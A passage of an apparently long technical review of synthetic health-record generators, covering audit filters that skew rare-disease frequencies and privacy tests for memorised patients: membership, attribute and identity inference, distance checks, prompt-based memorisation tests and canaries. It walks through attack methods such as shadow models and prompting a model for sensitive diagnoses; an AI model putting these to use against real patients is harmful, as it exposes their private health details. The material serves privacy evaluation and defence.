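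Neither method is necessarily more accurate about real men. If 10% of them come to hospital with nausea, blocking tokens preserves that figure, while rejecting records cuts it almost in half. But blocking tokens gives all the men with nausea gastritis. For Coogee's laboratory results, the distortion is probably negligible, because any decile can follow any test and the model should rarely generate anything else there.

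Rules that depend on later events are harder to enforce this way. In MIMIC-IV, diagnoses come at the end of a stay, so when the model generates an insulin token, the software can't yet check whether a diagnosis will justify it. The software could keep the stay from ending until a suitable diagnosis appears, but then a single mistaken dose of insulin could give a healthy synthetic patient a diabetes diagnosis.

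### Medical knowledge and fixed transitions

Zhou and colleagues also built medical knowledge into Coogee. They computed a list of numbers for each code from written descriptions of the codes and from PrimeKG, a database of 4 million relationships between diseases, drugs and biological processes. Related codes get similar numbers, so the model can learn about a rare disease partly from more common, related diseases. These fixed numbers account for 37 million of Coogee's 50 million parameters.

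The benefit was modest. Adding this knowledge raised R² from 0.981 to 0.990 for single codes and from 0.899 to 0.930 for pairs of codes within a visit. The AUROC for predicting death with models trained on synthetic data rose from 0.689 to 0.711, but the margins of error overlapped widely.

The added knowledge makes some codes more alike, but it does not rule out any combination of codes. PrimeKG also has no entries for demographics, laboratory tests or time gaps, so Coogee uses only their written descriptions. As a result, little connects the token for a male patient with the codes that cannot apply to him.

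A stricter option is to make some decisions without the transformer. Kord and Hess (2026), in *Train-Only-Constrained LM for Synthetic Clinical Trajectories*, generate six laboratory-style measurements per visit. A small transformer chooses which fifth of the usual range each value falls in. Whether the value is rising, flat or falling comes from a table of nine probabilities calculated from the training data. Anyone can read and check this table. For a rising measurement, for example, it might give a 60% chance that the measurement keeps rising, 30% that it levels off and 10% that it falls.

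These restrictions reduced the error in the directions, measured against the test data, from 0.38 to 0.06. This improvement is close to automatic, since the directions come from a table fitted to the same kind of data. The AUROC of a classifier used to distinguish the transformer's output from the test data also fell, from 0.90 to 0.50.

The table uses only the previous direction of the same measurement, so it cannot represent a potassium level that falls because of treatment. It also reproduces any errors in the training data. Nothing in the method, as Kord and Hess describe it, makes the direction agree with the values, so a measurement could drop from the highest fifth to the lowest while it is labeled as rising.

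A simpler sampler that used only the overall frequencies and the transition tables, with no transformer, came closer to the test data than the full model did on one overall measure of distance (0.008, compared with 0.031). The full model did better on the directions. A prediction model trained on the full model's synthetic data explained 62% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 83% for one trained on the original data, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out equal performance. All of these results come from 5,000 simulated patients, and Kord and Hess have not yet tested the method on real records.

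### What rejection removes

Rejecting bad records needs no change to the model, but it can change which diseases appear in the dataset. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 records, 100 of them for patients with a rare disease. Its training data included few such patients, so 40% of their records contain a contradiction, compared with 20% of the others. The auditor catches 80% of the contradictory records in both groups. It also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound records for other patients and 30% of those for patients with the rare disease, whose unusual findings look like mistakes.

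| | Rare disease | All other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Records generated | 100 | 9,900 |
| Contradictory records that pass | 8 | 396 |
| Sound records that pass | 42 | 7,128 |
| Total that pass | 50 | 7,524 |

The audit lowers the share of contradictory records from 20% to 5%, but it also lowers the frequency of the rare disease from 1% to 0.66%. Generating another 10,000 records and filtering them in the same way would not help, because the new batch would have the same bias.

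Even a perfect auditor would shift the frequency. If it rejected every contradictory record and no sound ones, 60 patients with the rare disease and 7,920 others would remain, a frequency of 0.75%. In general, if a share p of the generated patients have the disease, and the auditor keeps a share a of them and a share b of everyone else, the new frequency is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The frequency stays the same only if a and b are equal. A developer who knows both can correct the frequency by generating extra patients with the disease. The imperfect auditor keeps 50% of patients with the disease and 76% of those without it, so generating 152 with the disease for every 9,900 without it would bring the frequency back to 1%. Giving each surviving record with the disease more weight in the analysis would also work. But if the auditor rejects every patient whose disease takes an unusual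 course, neither correction will restore those patients.

Coogee shows signs of this effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score for predicting length of stay to the auditor's removal of extreme outliers, which in a hospital are often the sickest patients. They also excluded records that ran out of space in the context window from their comparison of code frequencies. About 9% of the real test patients have records too long for that window, and the average real visit has 331 codes, compared with 225 for the average synthetic one. The near-perfect match in code frequencies appears to have been measured on the generator's output before the audit, and Zhou and colleagues do not report it separately for the records that passed.

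Filters based on equations can have the same problem. The InterGenEHR+ team compared real patients' blood pH with the pH calculated from their bicarbonate and carbon dioxide. The two differed by 0.083 on average, partly because of noise in measurement and recording. A filter that rejected any mismatch above 0.05 could therefore remove a large share of real patients.

A developer can check what a filter removes by running it on the records of held-out real patients and comparing pass rates by disease, age and length of stay. If the filter rejects real patients with a rare disease at a much higher rate than those without it, the problem is in the filter. If the rates are similar for real patients but higher for synthetic patients with the disease, the problem is more likely in the generator.

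A realism filter is also more likely to keep copies of real patients' records. In both rounds of the Coogee study, every clinician and every language model gave real records higher average scores than synthetic ones. If 1% of the generated records were copies of training records, and the auditor kept 70% of the copies and 27% of the rest, as in the rough estimate from Qwen-3-Max's scores, copies would make up about 2.6% of the filtered dataset.

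## What synthetic records can reveal about real patients

Suppose a hospital removes the invented diabetes patient's name, address and record number before it trains a model. Her neighbour still knows that she was 58 when a doctor diagnosed her diabetes in spring 2019, and that an ambulance took her to hospital with a heart attack in November 2021. Each fact is ordinary on its own. Of a million patients in the database, perhaps 7,000 are women of her age, about 700 of those have type 2 diabetes, and 20 of those have also had a heart attack. Probably only one of the 20 had it two years and eight months after her diabetes diagnosis.

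Shifting a patient's dates, as the MIMIC team does, would not stop an outsider from recognizing her by the time between two events, because that gap stays the same. Privacy researchers use the term "quasi-identifiers" for facts that an outsider may already know. They usually treat the rest of the record, such as a later diagnosis of depression, as sensitive.

How much a neighbour can learn about a patient from a synthetic file depends on how much the model retained about her and on what the neighbour can access. The neighbour can't just look her up, because the file doesn't contain her record with the name removed.

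### What an outsider may hold

| The outsider has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Only the synthetic records | Searching for records that match a known person, counting unusual features, training another model on the file |
| Access to prompt the model | Entering the start of a known person's history and reading the continuations, or the probabilities if the software shows them |
| The model's weights | Calculating the exact probability of any record, generating without limit, examining the model's internal calculations |

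An attack can succeed without access to the model that generated the synthetic records. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that targets a single person. The attacker trains 1,000 imitation generators, called shadow models, on similar data, and includes the target's record in half of the training sets. The attacker then counts how many records in each shadow model's output match the target on random subsets of attributes, and trains a classifier to tell from these counts whether the target was in the training data. The attacker then applies the classifier to the counts from the published file. This attack takes a lot of computing and requires similar data and the target's own record.

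An outsider who can prompt the model can test directly whether it completes a known person's history correctly, as Stibbe and colleagues did in their reconstruction experiments. Anyone who uses a forecasting tool in a hospital has a limited form of this access, since the tool takes in a history and returns a predicted risk.

Attacks are stronger when the attacker also has the model's weights. Yao and colleagues attacked two diffusion models trained on non-medical tables, first with only the synthetic records and then with the full model. They measured the share of training records that each attack could identify without wrongly flagging any other record. With the synthetic records alone, the share was above 5% for most datasets and above 10% for some. With the full model, it was above 20% for most.

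### Membership, attributes and identity

Membership inference on a model trained on a general hospital population may reveal only that a person's record was in the training data, and so where the person was treated. It is far more serious when everyone in the training data has the same disease. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. An employer who found that a job applicant's record was in its training data would know that the applicant has had cancer.

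Most published privacy tests do not measure how easily an attacker could discover someone's diagnosis. Suppose a generator learned from patients with HIV. Testers usually mix its training patients with other HIV patients and try to tell the two groups apart, so an attacker in their position would already know that everyone on the list has HIV. An attacker trying to discover a neighbour's HIV status would start with a list of people with and without the virus, and might succeed more or less often than the testers did. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, point out that researchers often justify a test by describing an attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis, but then measure the success of one who does.

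The privacy risk also depends on how much an attacker must already know. Someone who has a patient's complete record gains little by confirming that a hospital used it to train a model. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that prompts a model with part of a patient's history and uses the model's scores for each token to infer whether the patient's record was in the training data. A model fails if a successful prompt contains something that uniquely identifies the patient, such as a diagnosis no one else has.

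In attribute inference, the neighbour might find that nearly all the synthetic women who match the diabetes patient's age and medical history also have depression, and conclude that she has it too. If the neighbour tells her employer, she could be denied a promotion.

The difficulty is that useful synthetic data has to support some inferences of this kind. If depression is common after a heart attack, a good synthetic file will show it, and the neighbour could then make the same guess about a heart patient who was never in the database. Pilgram and colleagues therefore count only the additional accuracy for people in the training data, compared with similar people outside it. The guesses also have to be good in absolute terms. An AUROC of 0.9 for training patients and 0.6 for others suggests disclosure. With scores of 0.4 and 0.1 the difference is the same, but Pilgram and colleagues see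 no disclosure because both are worse than guessing. (An attacker who noticed a score of 0.1 could, however, reverse the guesses.)

A badly chosen baseline can make a privacy test nearly meaningless. In *EHR-Safe*, Yoon, Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) tested records from a GAN by using them to predict patients' sex, religion and marital status. For sex, a predictor trained on the synthetic records had an AUROC of 0.681 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.696 for one trained on the original records. An attacker with the synthetic records could therefore do almost as well as one with the original records, which the hospital wants to protect. This offers little reassurance, although Yoon and colleagues take it as a good result.

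Wang and Sun (2022) made a better comparison in *PromptEHR*. They trained one predictor on PromptEHR's synthetic records and another on held-out patients' records, then used each to guess codes missing from real training patients' records. At the most lenient setting, both wrongly guessed about 60% of the codes the patients did not have, but the predictor trained on synthetic records found only about half as many of the missing codes as the other. This suggests a low privacy risk. But PromptEHR also weakens real links between diseases, such as the one between diabetes and high blood pressure, which makes its records less useful to researchers as well as attackers.

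Identity disclosure means correctly linking a record to a real person. If a synthetic record showed the diabetes patient's exact sequence of diagnoses and gaps, the neighbour might recognise her and read the rest of her history, including a pregnancy she had told no one about. But the match could be a coincidence and the pregnancy fictional, and the neighbour would then believe something false about her.

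Pilgram and colleagues know of no measure that meaningfully captures identity disclosure from synthetic data. Yoon and colleagues did report a re-identification score, with held-out real patients as the baseline. The score was 0.061 on MIMIC-III, against a baseline of 0.049, and 0.085 on eICU, against 0.068. They call these results very close to ideal, although both scores are about a quarter higher than the baseline.

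### Four tests with the same name

The developers of PromptEHR, HALO, CEHR-GPT and RawMed all report a membership inference test, and all of them got results close to 0.5, the score for guessing. Stibbe and colleagues compared the four tests and found that they have little in common:

| Generator | How the test represents a patient | What the attacker measures | Whom the attacker names as training patients | Score |
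|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | Visits in order, with separate lists of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests | How well a model trained on the synthetic records predicts the patient's visits | Those chosen by a trained classifier | AUROC 0.505 |
| HALO | Visits in order, each a set of codes, plus disease labels | Number of differences from the synthetic records | The closest half | Accuracy 0.501 for outpatients, 0.492 for inpatients |
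| CEHR-GPT | A single list of age, sex, race and all codes, without order or dates | Squared distance to the nearest synthetic record | Those at a distance below 5 | Accuracy 0.4997 |
| RawMed | The last events in a 12-hour window, as a fixed grid of tokens | Number of grid positions that differ from the nearest synthetic record | Those below an unpublished threshold | Accuracy 0.498 on MIMIC-IV, 0.497 on eICU |

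These scores don't show whether HALO or PromptEHR is safer, because the tests used different patients and different attacks. A score near 0.5 may mean only that the attack was weak.

In CEHR-GPT's test, each code that appears in only one of the two records adds 1 to the distance between them. If a synthetic record reproduced 95 of a patient's 100 codes and matched everything else, the distance would be 5, and the attacker would conclude that the patient was not in the training data. Only 7% of the records fell below the threshold, so if half of the tested patients came from the training data, the accuracy could not have exceeded 57%, even if every patient the attacker named had been a training patient. The test also ignores the order and timing of events, though the successor model from Pang and colleagues records the gaps between events to the day, and those gaps might identify someone.

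The RawMed test keeps the order of events, but it seems to compare the two grids position by position. If a copy left out one early event, all the later ones would shift, and the two records would look very different. Because RawMed writes numbers digit by digit, a blood test result of 7.5 instead of 7.4 could add as much to the measured difference as a different drug.

HALO's test always labels half of the patients as training patients, however many the model has memorised. Theodorou and colleagues also ran a second attack, based on the probability that HALO assigns to each patient's record. This attack requires access to the model, whereas the first needs only the synthetic file, so the two measure different risks.

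Wang and Sun trained their classifier to tell synthetic records from those of held-out patients, then used it to tell training patients from held-out ones. This works only if training patients resemble the synthetic records. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a simple classifier told PromptEHR's records from real ones almost every time. Wang and Sun's classifier may therefore have learned to spot unrealistic records, which would not help it find real training patients. They acknowledge that more advanced attacks might succeed.

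Chen and colleagues define "membership inference risk" differently, as the average distance from each real record to the nearest synthetic one. Their measure does not involve guessing who was in the training data. According to their table, only about half of the 48 generation methods they reviewed came with any membership test.

### How an average hides exposed patients

Suppose an attacker makes a guess about each of 10,000 patients. The model has memorised 50 of them so well that the attacker is certain to be right, and for the other 9,950 the attacker can only toss a coin. The expected number of correct guesses is

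50 + 9,950/2 = 5,025

The accuracy is 50.25%. With 10,000 patients, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by half a percentage point in either direction, so this result would look like guessing even though 50 people have no protection.

If the attacker is certain about a share f of the patients and guesses for the rest, the accuracy is 0.5 + f/2. The published range for CEHR-GPT, 0.4997 plus or minus 0.0008, is therefore consistent with up to about one fully exposed patient in 1,000, and the 51% reported for Coogee with up to one in 50. There is no evidence that either model has memorised that many patients, but these averages cannot rule it out.

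### Unequal risk across patients

To measure one patient's risk, researchers have to compare models that trained on that patient's record with models that did not. Knolle and colleagues did this for seven medical datasets in a study published in *Nature*. The data included X-rays, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given patient. They then compared how confident the two groups of models were about that patient's record:

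AUC = Φ( (μ in − μ out) / √(σ² in + σ² out) )

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' confidence on a logarithmic scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is the probability that confidence in a record is higher for a model trained on it than for a model that wasn't. If the two groups of models have the same standard deviation, their means must be about 2.3 standard deviations apart to give an AUC of 0.95. A patient with several records gets the highest of those records' scores, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

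The attack's average success was close to guessing, but in every dataset Knolle and colleagues found a small number of patients whom it could identify almost perfectly. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 200 models the highest score among several hundred thousand unaffected records might reach about 0.7, but not 0.95.

The number of highly exposed patients grew with the size of the model. On a set of 16,523 skin images, attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 for no patients with the smallest network, one in 10,000 with a larger one, and one in 1,000 with a transformer. The transformer's figure rose to one in 10 when the images had twice the resolution. The larger models were also better at diagnosis. Attacks succeeded less often on a much bigger set of chest X-rays, but the trend was similar.

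Some groups were more exposed than others. Among the 1% of emergency department records most vulnerable to the attack, records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common than in the whole dataset. Records from Black patients were 31% more common, and those from cancer patients 18%. Among the most exposed mammograms, suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common as overall, even though the models were trained only to assess breast density. Small groups tended to be overrepresented among the most exposed records, but the link with group size was weak to moderate.

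The attacker did not always need the full record. For the emergency department data, Knolle and colleagues hid all but 20 of the 64 items, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack weakened overall, but some patients were still highly exposed.

They also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison. The attack needed no training or specialised hardware and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Here the patients in the training data came from one hospital and those outside it from another, so the attack may have succeeded partly by picking up differences between the hospitals.

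These models all make diagnoses rather than generate records. Knolle and colleagues state that the same attack would work on generative models with little change, but nobody has yet measured individual risk in this way for a transformer that writes health records. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* (2026) reports that Knolle plans to study generative models for healthcare next. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, gives some reason to expect a similar pattern, since it cites earlier work in which memorisation by medical generative models depended on how rare and distinctive a sample was.

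### Distance to the nearest record

Many developers rely on a simpler test that involves no attack. For each synthetic record x, they find the distance to the closest of the training records t:

d(x) = minₜ dist(x, t)

For coded records, the distance between two records might be the number of codes that differ. The developers then calculate the same distances for held-out patients. The synthetic file usually passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as that for the held-out patients. As in the check on Delphi-2M's output, people outside the training data show how much similarity to expect by chance.

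Yao and colleagues tested whether passing means that a file is safe. They used three older types of generator on census and bank data, for nine combinations of generator and dataset. In seven of the nine, every synthetic file passed, even when they added two further similarity tests. In most of the nine, membership attacks still found many vulnerable records among the 100 targeted, and the AUC was above 0.8 for some records.

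Those 100 records were outliers, chosen because they seemed likely to be vulnerable, so Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records for one combination. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200, although every file had passed. Files with larger average distances were no safer.

One case shows how a distance test can miss an obvious leak. Only one person in the census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When a GAN trained on data that included this person, 92% of its synthetic files contained that value, compared with none when the person was left out. Anyone who sees the value in a published file knows that this person's record was in the training data. The distance test gives native country no more weight than any other attribute, and the synthetic records that contained the value were not the ones closest to the real person.

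A diagnosis that only one patient has could identify that patient. If developers built a model's vocabulary from the training data and published it, the list of tokens alone might be enough to identify them.

The attack rates may not carry over to hospital data. Yao and colleagues gave the attacker the target's full record and similar data for training 1,000 shadow models. In the experiment on all training records, the generator was trained on only 1,000 people's records. One patient among 200,000 usually has less influence on a model than one among 1,000. But a patient trajectory with hundreds of events can be unique in many more ways than a census row with 15 columns.

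Distance tests can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) notes that where real records cluster, a synthetic record will lie close to some of them even if no single person influenced it. For example, many patients have one visit and one common diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' independent draws cannot memorise anyone's combination of diseases, yet they exactly matched 0.9% of real patients.

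Three of the four membership tests that Stibbe and colleagues compared also depend on distance to synthetic records, so they could miss a single revealing code.

### What the expert panel recommends

Pilgram and colleagues had 13 data privacy specialists anonymously score proposed statements over three rounds. The panel agreed on ten recommendations, including that developers should not use similarity between records as a privacy measure by itself. Pilgram and colleagues give two reasons for this besides false alarms. One synthetic record may be the closest match for many real patients, which is different from being the closest match for only one. A synthetic record can also match someone's age, sex and postcode while everything sensitive in it is wrong.

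The panel recommends measuring membership and attribute disclosure instead, starting with an explicit list of what the attacker is likely to know. Assuming that the attacker knows everything may underestimate the risk, because a distinctive fact can get lost among hundreds of ordinary ones when a test compares complete records. In Pilgram and colleagues' simulations, membership attacks did worse on average as they used more attributes.

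Developers should also calculate the risk for every record, not just for a group they expect to be vulnerable. In their experiment, Yao and colleagues selected 100 records as outliers and missed many of the vulnerable ones.

The panel also recommends comparing the F1 score, which often appears in membership tests, with the score an attacker would get by guessing that every patient is in the training data. If half of a region's patients are in the training data, this strategy has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. If only 1% are, it scores 0.02. An F1 score is therefore informative only alongside this baseline. Because two files from the same generator can differ by chance, the panel wants developers to report results for individual synthetic files and across several of them.

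The panel could not agree on how much risk is acceptable. Some researchers accept a membership F1 score of up to 0.2 after adjusting for guessing, but the panel was uncertain about this limit. Pilgram and colleagues found no established threshold for attribute disclosure. Their recommendations cover tables with one row per person. Applying them to trajectories raises other questions, such as whether an outsider would know the exact gap between two visits or only the year of each.

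### Distance as a first screen

Checking distances is still a good first step. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, use them to find out whether a generator has copied real records or only slightly altered them. They accept that an exact match need not be risky when few combinations of values are possible. *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* stresses that the calculation is easy and works for any generator, even one whose inner workings are secret.

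Almost no hospital could afford to train a model the size of Comet-L 200 times. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and most of their models had only about 1.5 million parameters.

A distance check would have caught the copied patients in Chen and colleagues' Resample baseline, and Yao and colleagues agree that distance tests can detect such wholesale copying. A failed check is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but a pass provides little information about individual patients.

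The check is more useful if developers look at the closest matches as well as the 5th percentile. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 synthetic records are exact copies. The file can still pass if the other 96,000 are somewhat less like the training patients than held-out patients are. Counting exact matches separately would reveal the copies, especially among long records, which are unlikely to match by chance.

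Developers should be careful about who can see the similarity scores of synthetic records. Yao and colleagues cite an attack by Ganev and De Cristofaro in which outsiders could repeatedly request records with chosen features, see their similarity scores, and use those scores to reconstruct entire training records.

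## Testing a model for memorised patients

Suppose the neighbour of the invented diabetes patient prompts a model trained on the patient's record. The neighbour enters the patient's age, diabetes and heart attack, and the model generates a diagnosis of depression. As with a guess from a synthetic file, the diagnosis may come from the patient's own record or from the records of the many other heart patients who became depressed.

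A correct continuation can therefore come from recalling one patient or from sound medical inference, and the output looks the same either way. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 36-year-old. A model should suggest tuberculosis if the prompt contains weight loss and a cough. If the prompt contains only high blood pressure and knee pain, the model should not suggest tuberculosis just because the patient had it in the training data.

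### What counts as memorised

The usual definition of memorisation comes from research on language models. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) call a passage extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. In their example, a phone number follows the words "My phone number is" in the training data, and it is extractable if the model produces it when prompted with those four words.

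Exact reproduction is a strict standard. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, also count partial matches. They prompt a model with 32 tokens and calculate the share of the next 32 that it reproduces in the correct positions.

Stibbe and colleagues point out that the definition of extractability applies naturally to health records, with the start of a trajectory as the prompt. But much of a medical record can be predicted from what came earlier, unlike a phone number in a piece of text. ETHOS represents the diabetes patient's metformin as three tokens, A10, B and A02. If metformin is the most likely event after a new diabetes diagnosis, a model will produce those tokens for her and for thousands of people it was never trained on. The definition would still count her metformin as extracted.

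To separate the two, a developer needs to know how the forecast would have looked without the patient:

memorisation = P(event | model trained with the patient) − P(event | model trained without the patient)

Suppose depression appears in 35% of continuations from a model trained with a patient's record. If it appears in 33% from a model trained without that record, nearly all of the forecast comes from general medical patterns, but if it appears in only 4%, most of the forecast comes from memorisation. Measuring this for each patient requires many models, so Knolle and colleagues trained 200 small ones per dataset. Carlini and colleagues consider that impractical for large language models. Auditors of health record models have looked for substitutes that need less computation, such as comparing training patients with held-out ones, altering the prompt, or planting random labels in the training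 data.

### Six tests on EHRMamba2

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests and tried them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV. EHRMamba2 uses the Mamba design, which compresses the patient's history into a running summary, whereas a transformer uses attention to look back at every earlier event. Both write a record one token at a time, so the same tests work on a transformer, though the results might differ.

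| Test | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Measures how close 100 generated codes come to the patient's real ones | Closer with longer prompts |
| Sensitivity | Checks whether the model generates a sensitive diagnosis that the prompt leaves out | AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 with 50 codes |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal numbers | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 |
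| Membership | Uses token probabilities to tell training patients from others | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changes the patient's age and repeats the prompt | Gradual changes in the examples discussed |
| Subgroup | Looks separately at rare diagnoses and at patients over 85 | Two rare diagnoses of concern, nothing for the over-85s |

The prompts contained either no information, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. Varying the prompts shows how much an attacker would already have to know.

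For the trajectory test, the researchers used a distance measure that counts near matches as well as exact ones. It pairs the codes in the generated sequence with those in the real one so as to minimise the total difference. The difference between two paired codes is smaller if they are medically similar, such as two related antibiotics, and grows with every hour between them. Across 3,000 training patients, longer prompts gave closer matches. The closest matches were short records of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results. A copy of such a record would expose very little, so a small distance does not reliably indicate harm.

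The researchers also had the model generate codes without a prompt. Common codes appeared about as often as in the training data, but rare ones appeared too seldom, whereas CEHR-XGPT produced them too often. Having too few rare codes lowers the chance that a synthetic file exposes someone through a diagnosis that hardly anyone else has, but it also makes the file less useful for studying rare diseases. The model may still have retained information about patients with rare diagnoses, since a prompt with the right details might bring the diagnosis out.

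### Sensitive diagnoses from 50 codes

The sensitivity test comes closer to what a neighbour or employer might try. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose three groups of stigmatised conditions, removed directly related codes from each prompt, and generated hundreds of continuations per patient. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. The total number flagged in this table is calculated from the published precision:

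| Condition | Patients who have it | AUROC, age alone | AUROC, 50 codes | Flagged from 50 codes | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, such as HIV or hepatitis C | 4.7% | 0.548 | 0.742 | 56 | 23 |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.622 | 0.751 | 281 | 162 |
| Mental illness, such as schizophrenia | 6.0% | 0.604 | 0.724 | 280 | 202 |

Given only a patient's age, the model forecast these conditions only a little better than guessing and flagged no one. Given 50 codes, it still missed most patients with the conditions, but 72% of those it flagged for mental illness had one, which is 12 times the overall rate. An attacker might well act on such a flag.

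We cannot tell from the table whether memorisation contributed to the results. A model that had learned only general medicine would also predict better from 50 codes than from an age, and AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75 are ordinary for predictions about patients the model has never seen. Running the same test on held-out patients would largely answer the question, but Tonekaboni and colleagues do not report that comparison.

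They examined individual cases instead. One patient's prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model generated HIV in over 30% of continuations. They accept this as a reasonable inference. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and soon discharged. The model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which they treat as a failure because they see no relevant clue in the prompt. A doctor might disagree, since heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls. The result is also only one percentage point above the 30% cut-off, a difference within the random error for a few hundred continuations.

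### Changing the patient's age

Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the age in the prompts for flagged patients and generated new continuations. They reason that a diagnosis based on general medical knowledge should still appear after this change, so if the sensitive diagnosis disappears, the model must have memorised the individual. In their appendix, they give the opposite interpretation, that a diagnosis suggests memorisation if it persists.

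Neither rule works without knowing how the real risk varies with age. In one of their examples, the forecast of alcohol abuse fell as the age in the prompt rose, which could reflect lower rates among older patients. The shape of the change is more informative than its size. A forecast of 31% at age 48, 30% at 47 and 49, and 10% at 85 would fit a general pattern. A forecast of 31% at 48 but 4% at both 47 and 49 would be very suspicious, because real risk does not change that abruptly for a single year of age. The original ETHOS grouped ages into five-year bands, so it could not reveal such a spike.

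The researchers checked the test on a toy model that generates digits. They built in a rule that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 must lead to a 9, which is otherwise rare. When they replaced the 0 with another digit, the share of outputs containing a 9 fell from 100% to about 2.5%. The test can therefore detect that an output depends on one detail, but not why. Changing "female" to "male" in a prompt should also make ovarian cysts vanish from the output, but that would reflect correct medical knowledge rather than a memorised patient.

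### Weak probes and rare patients

The probing test gave reassuring results, but they may reflect the probe more than the model. A classifier trained to detect substance abuse from the model's internal numbers reached an AUROC of at most 0.55, even when trained on data from some of the model's own training patients. Yet the model's own forecasts from 50 codes reached 0.751, so the information was evidently available to the model and the classifier failed to detect it.

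The membership test compares training patients with others. It averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in each record, since a record from the training data should contain fewer tokens that the model gives very low probability. Across 10,000 records, using up to 1,024 tokens from each, training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The result is an average, as in the membership tests on other generators, so a few exposed patients would hardly change it.

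For the subgroup test, Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the training data. Two prompts gave worrying results, one with dependence on sedatives and one with a mild manic episode. But both codes come close to revealing the sensitive condition themselves. Manic episodes are on the researchers' own list of sensitive mental illnesses, so a related code in the model's output is not necessarily a disclosure.

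The test found no memorised patients among those over 85, but it had little chance of finding any. Judging from the published figures, the sensitivity test covered roughly 28,000 patients. If 5% of them were over 85, as in the full dataset, only about eight in that group had a substance abuse diagnosis that the model could reveal.

### Training patients against held-out patients

In November 2026, Stibbe and colleagues published an audit that includes the missing comparison. They had trained their model, a transformer in the style of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), on MIMIC-IV with the ETHOS tokens. They tested it early in training, when its prediction error on held-out patients was lowest, and at the end of the four-day run.

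One test measured how well the model could reconstruct patient records. The researchers took 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with at least 500 tokens each, gave the model up to 400 tokens of a record, and had it predict tokens 401 to 500 by greedy decoding. Longer prompts helped in both groups, as expected if the model were using general medical knowledge. With 320 to 400 tokens of context, the model did 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on training patients than on held-out patients at the two later points.

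That is less than one extra correct token in 100, so most of what the model reconstructed was predictable without having seen the patient. But an average gain of 0.65 tokens could come from a tiny gain for every patient or from 1% of patients gaining 65 tokens each, which would be alarming for those patients. The test also left out patients with short records, who make up more than half of the dataset.

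The other test looked for depression, which about 12% of the patients have. The researchers chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis. They prompted the model with just enough of the start of each record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. No prompt contained the depression code. These short prompts are a clever choice, because they identify the patient while giving away little medical information that would help the model infer the answer. For each patient, the model generated 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens:

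| Patients | Point in training | Continuations with depression, training patients | Continuations with depression, held-out patients | Difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With depression | Early | 15.5% | 14.9% | +0.58 (−1.43 to +2.65) |
| With depression | Lowest error | 16.4% | 16.8% | −0.47 (−2.63 to +1.62) |
| With depression | End | 16.0% | 17.4% | −1.45 (−3.58 to +0.62) |
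| Without depression | Lowest error | 11.0% | 12.0% | −1.02 (−2.68 to +0.63) |

The model generated a depression diagnosis about 5 points more often for patients who had one. The gap was about as large among held-out patients as among training patients, so it must have come from clues in the prompt, such as age or an early diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the training patients might mistake it for a leak.

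The result does not rule out a few exposed patients. If a memorised patient's continuations always contained depression, instead of about 17% of the time, the upper end of the interval at the point of lowest error would allow for about six such patients among the 300. Stibbe and colleagues also note that the diagnosis may come too late in the record for the model to reach it. In about a third of the training patients with depression, it first appears after the 1,000th token, so even a perfect copy of the record might have ended before the diagnosis.

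### A random label for every patient

Both tests have to subtract medical inference from the result. A canary avoids the problem because there is nothing to infer. It is a random label that the auditor attaches to a training record, and it has no connection with the patient's health. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second copy of the model with canaries, as follows:

1. They randomly gave half of the patients the label A and the other half B, and placed the label just before the token that ends the record.
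2. They trained the model on these records in the usual way.
3. They gave the trained model each patient's record without the label and read off its scores for A and B as the next token.
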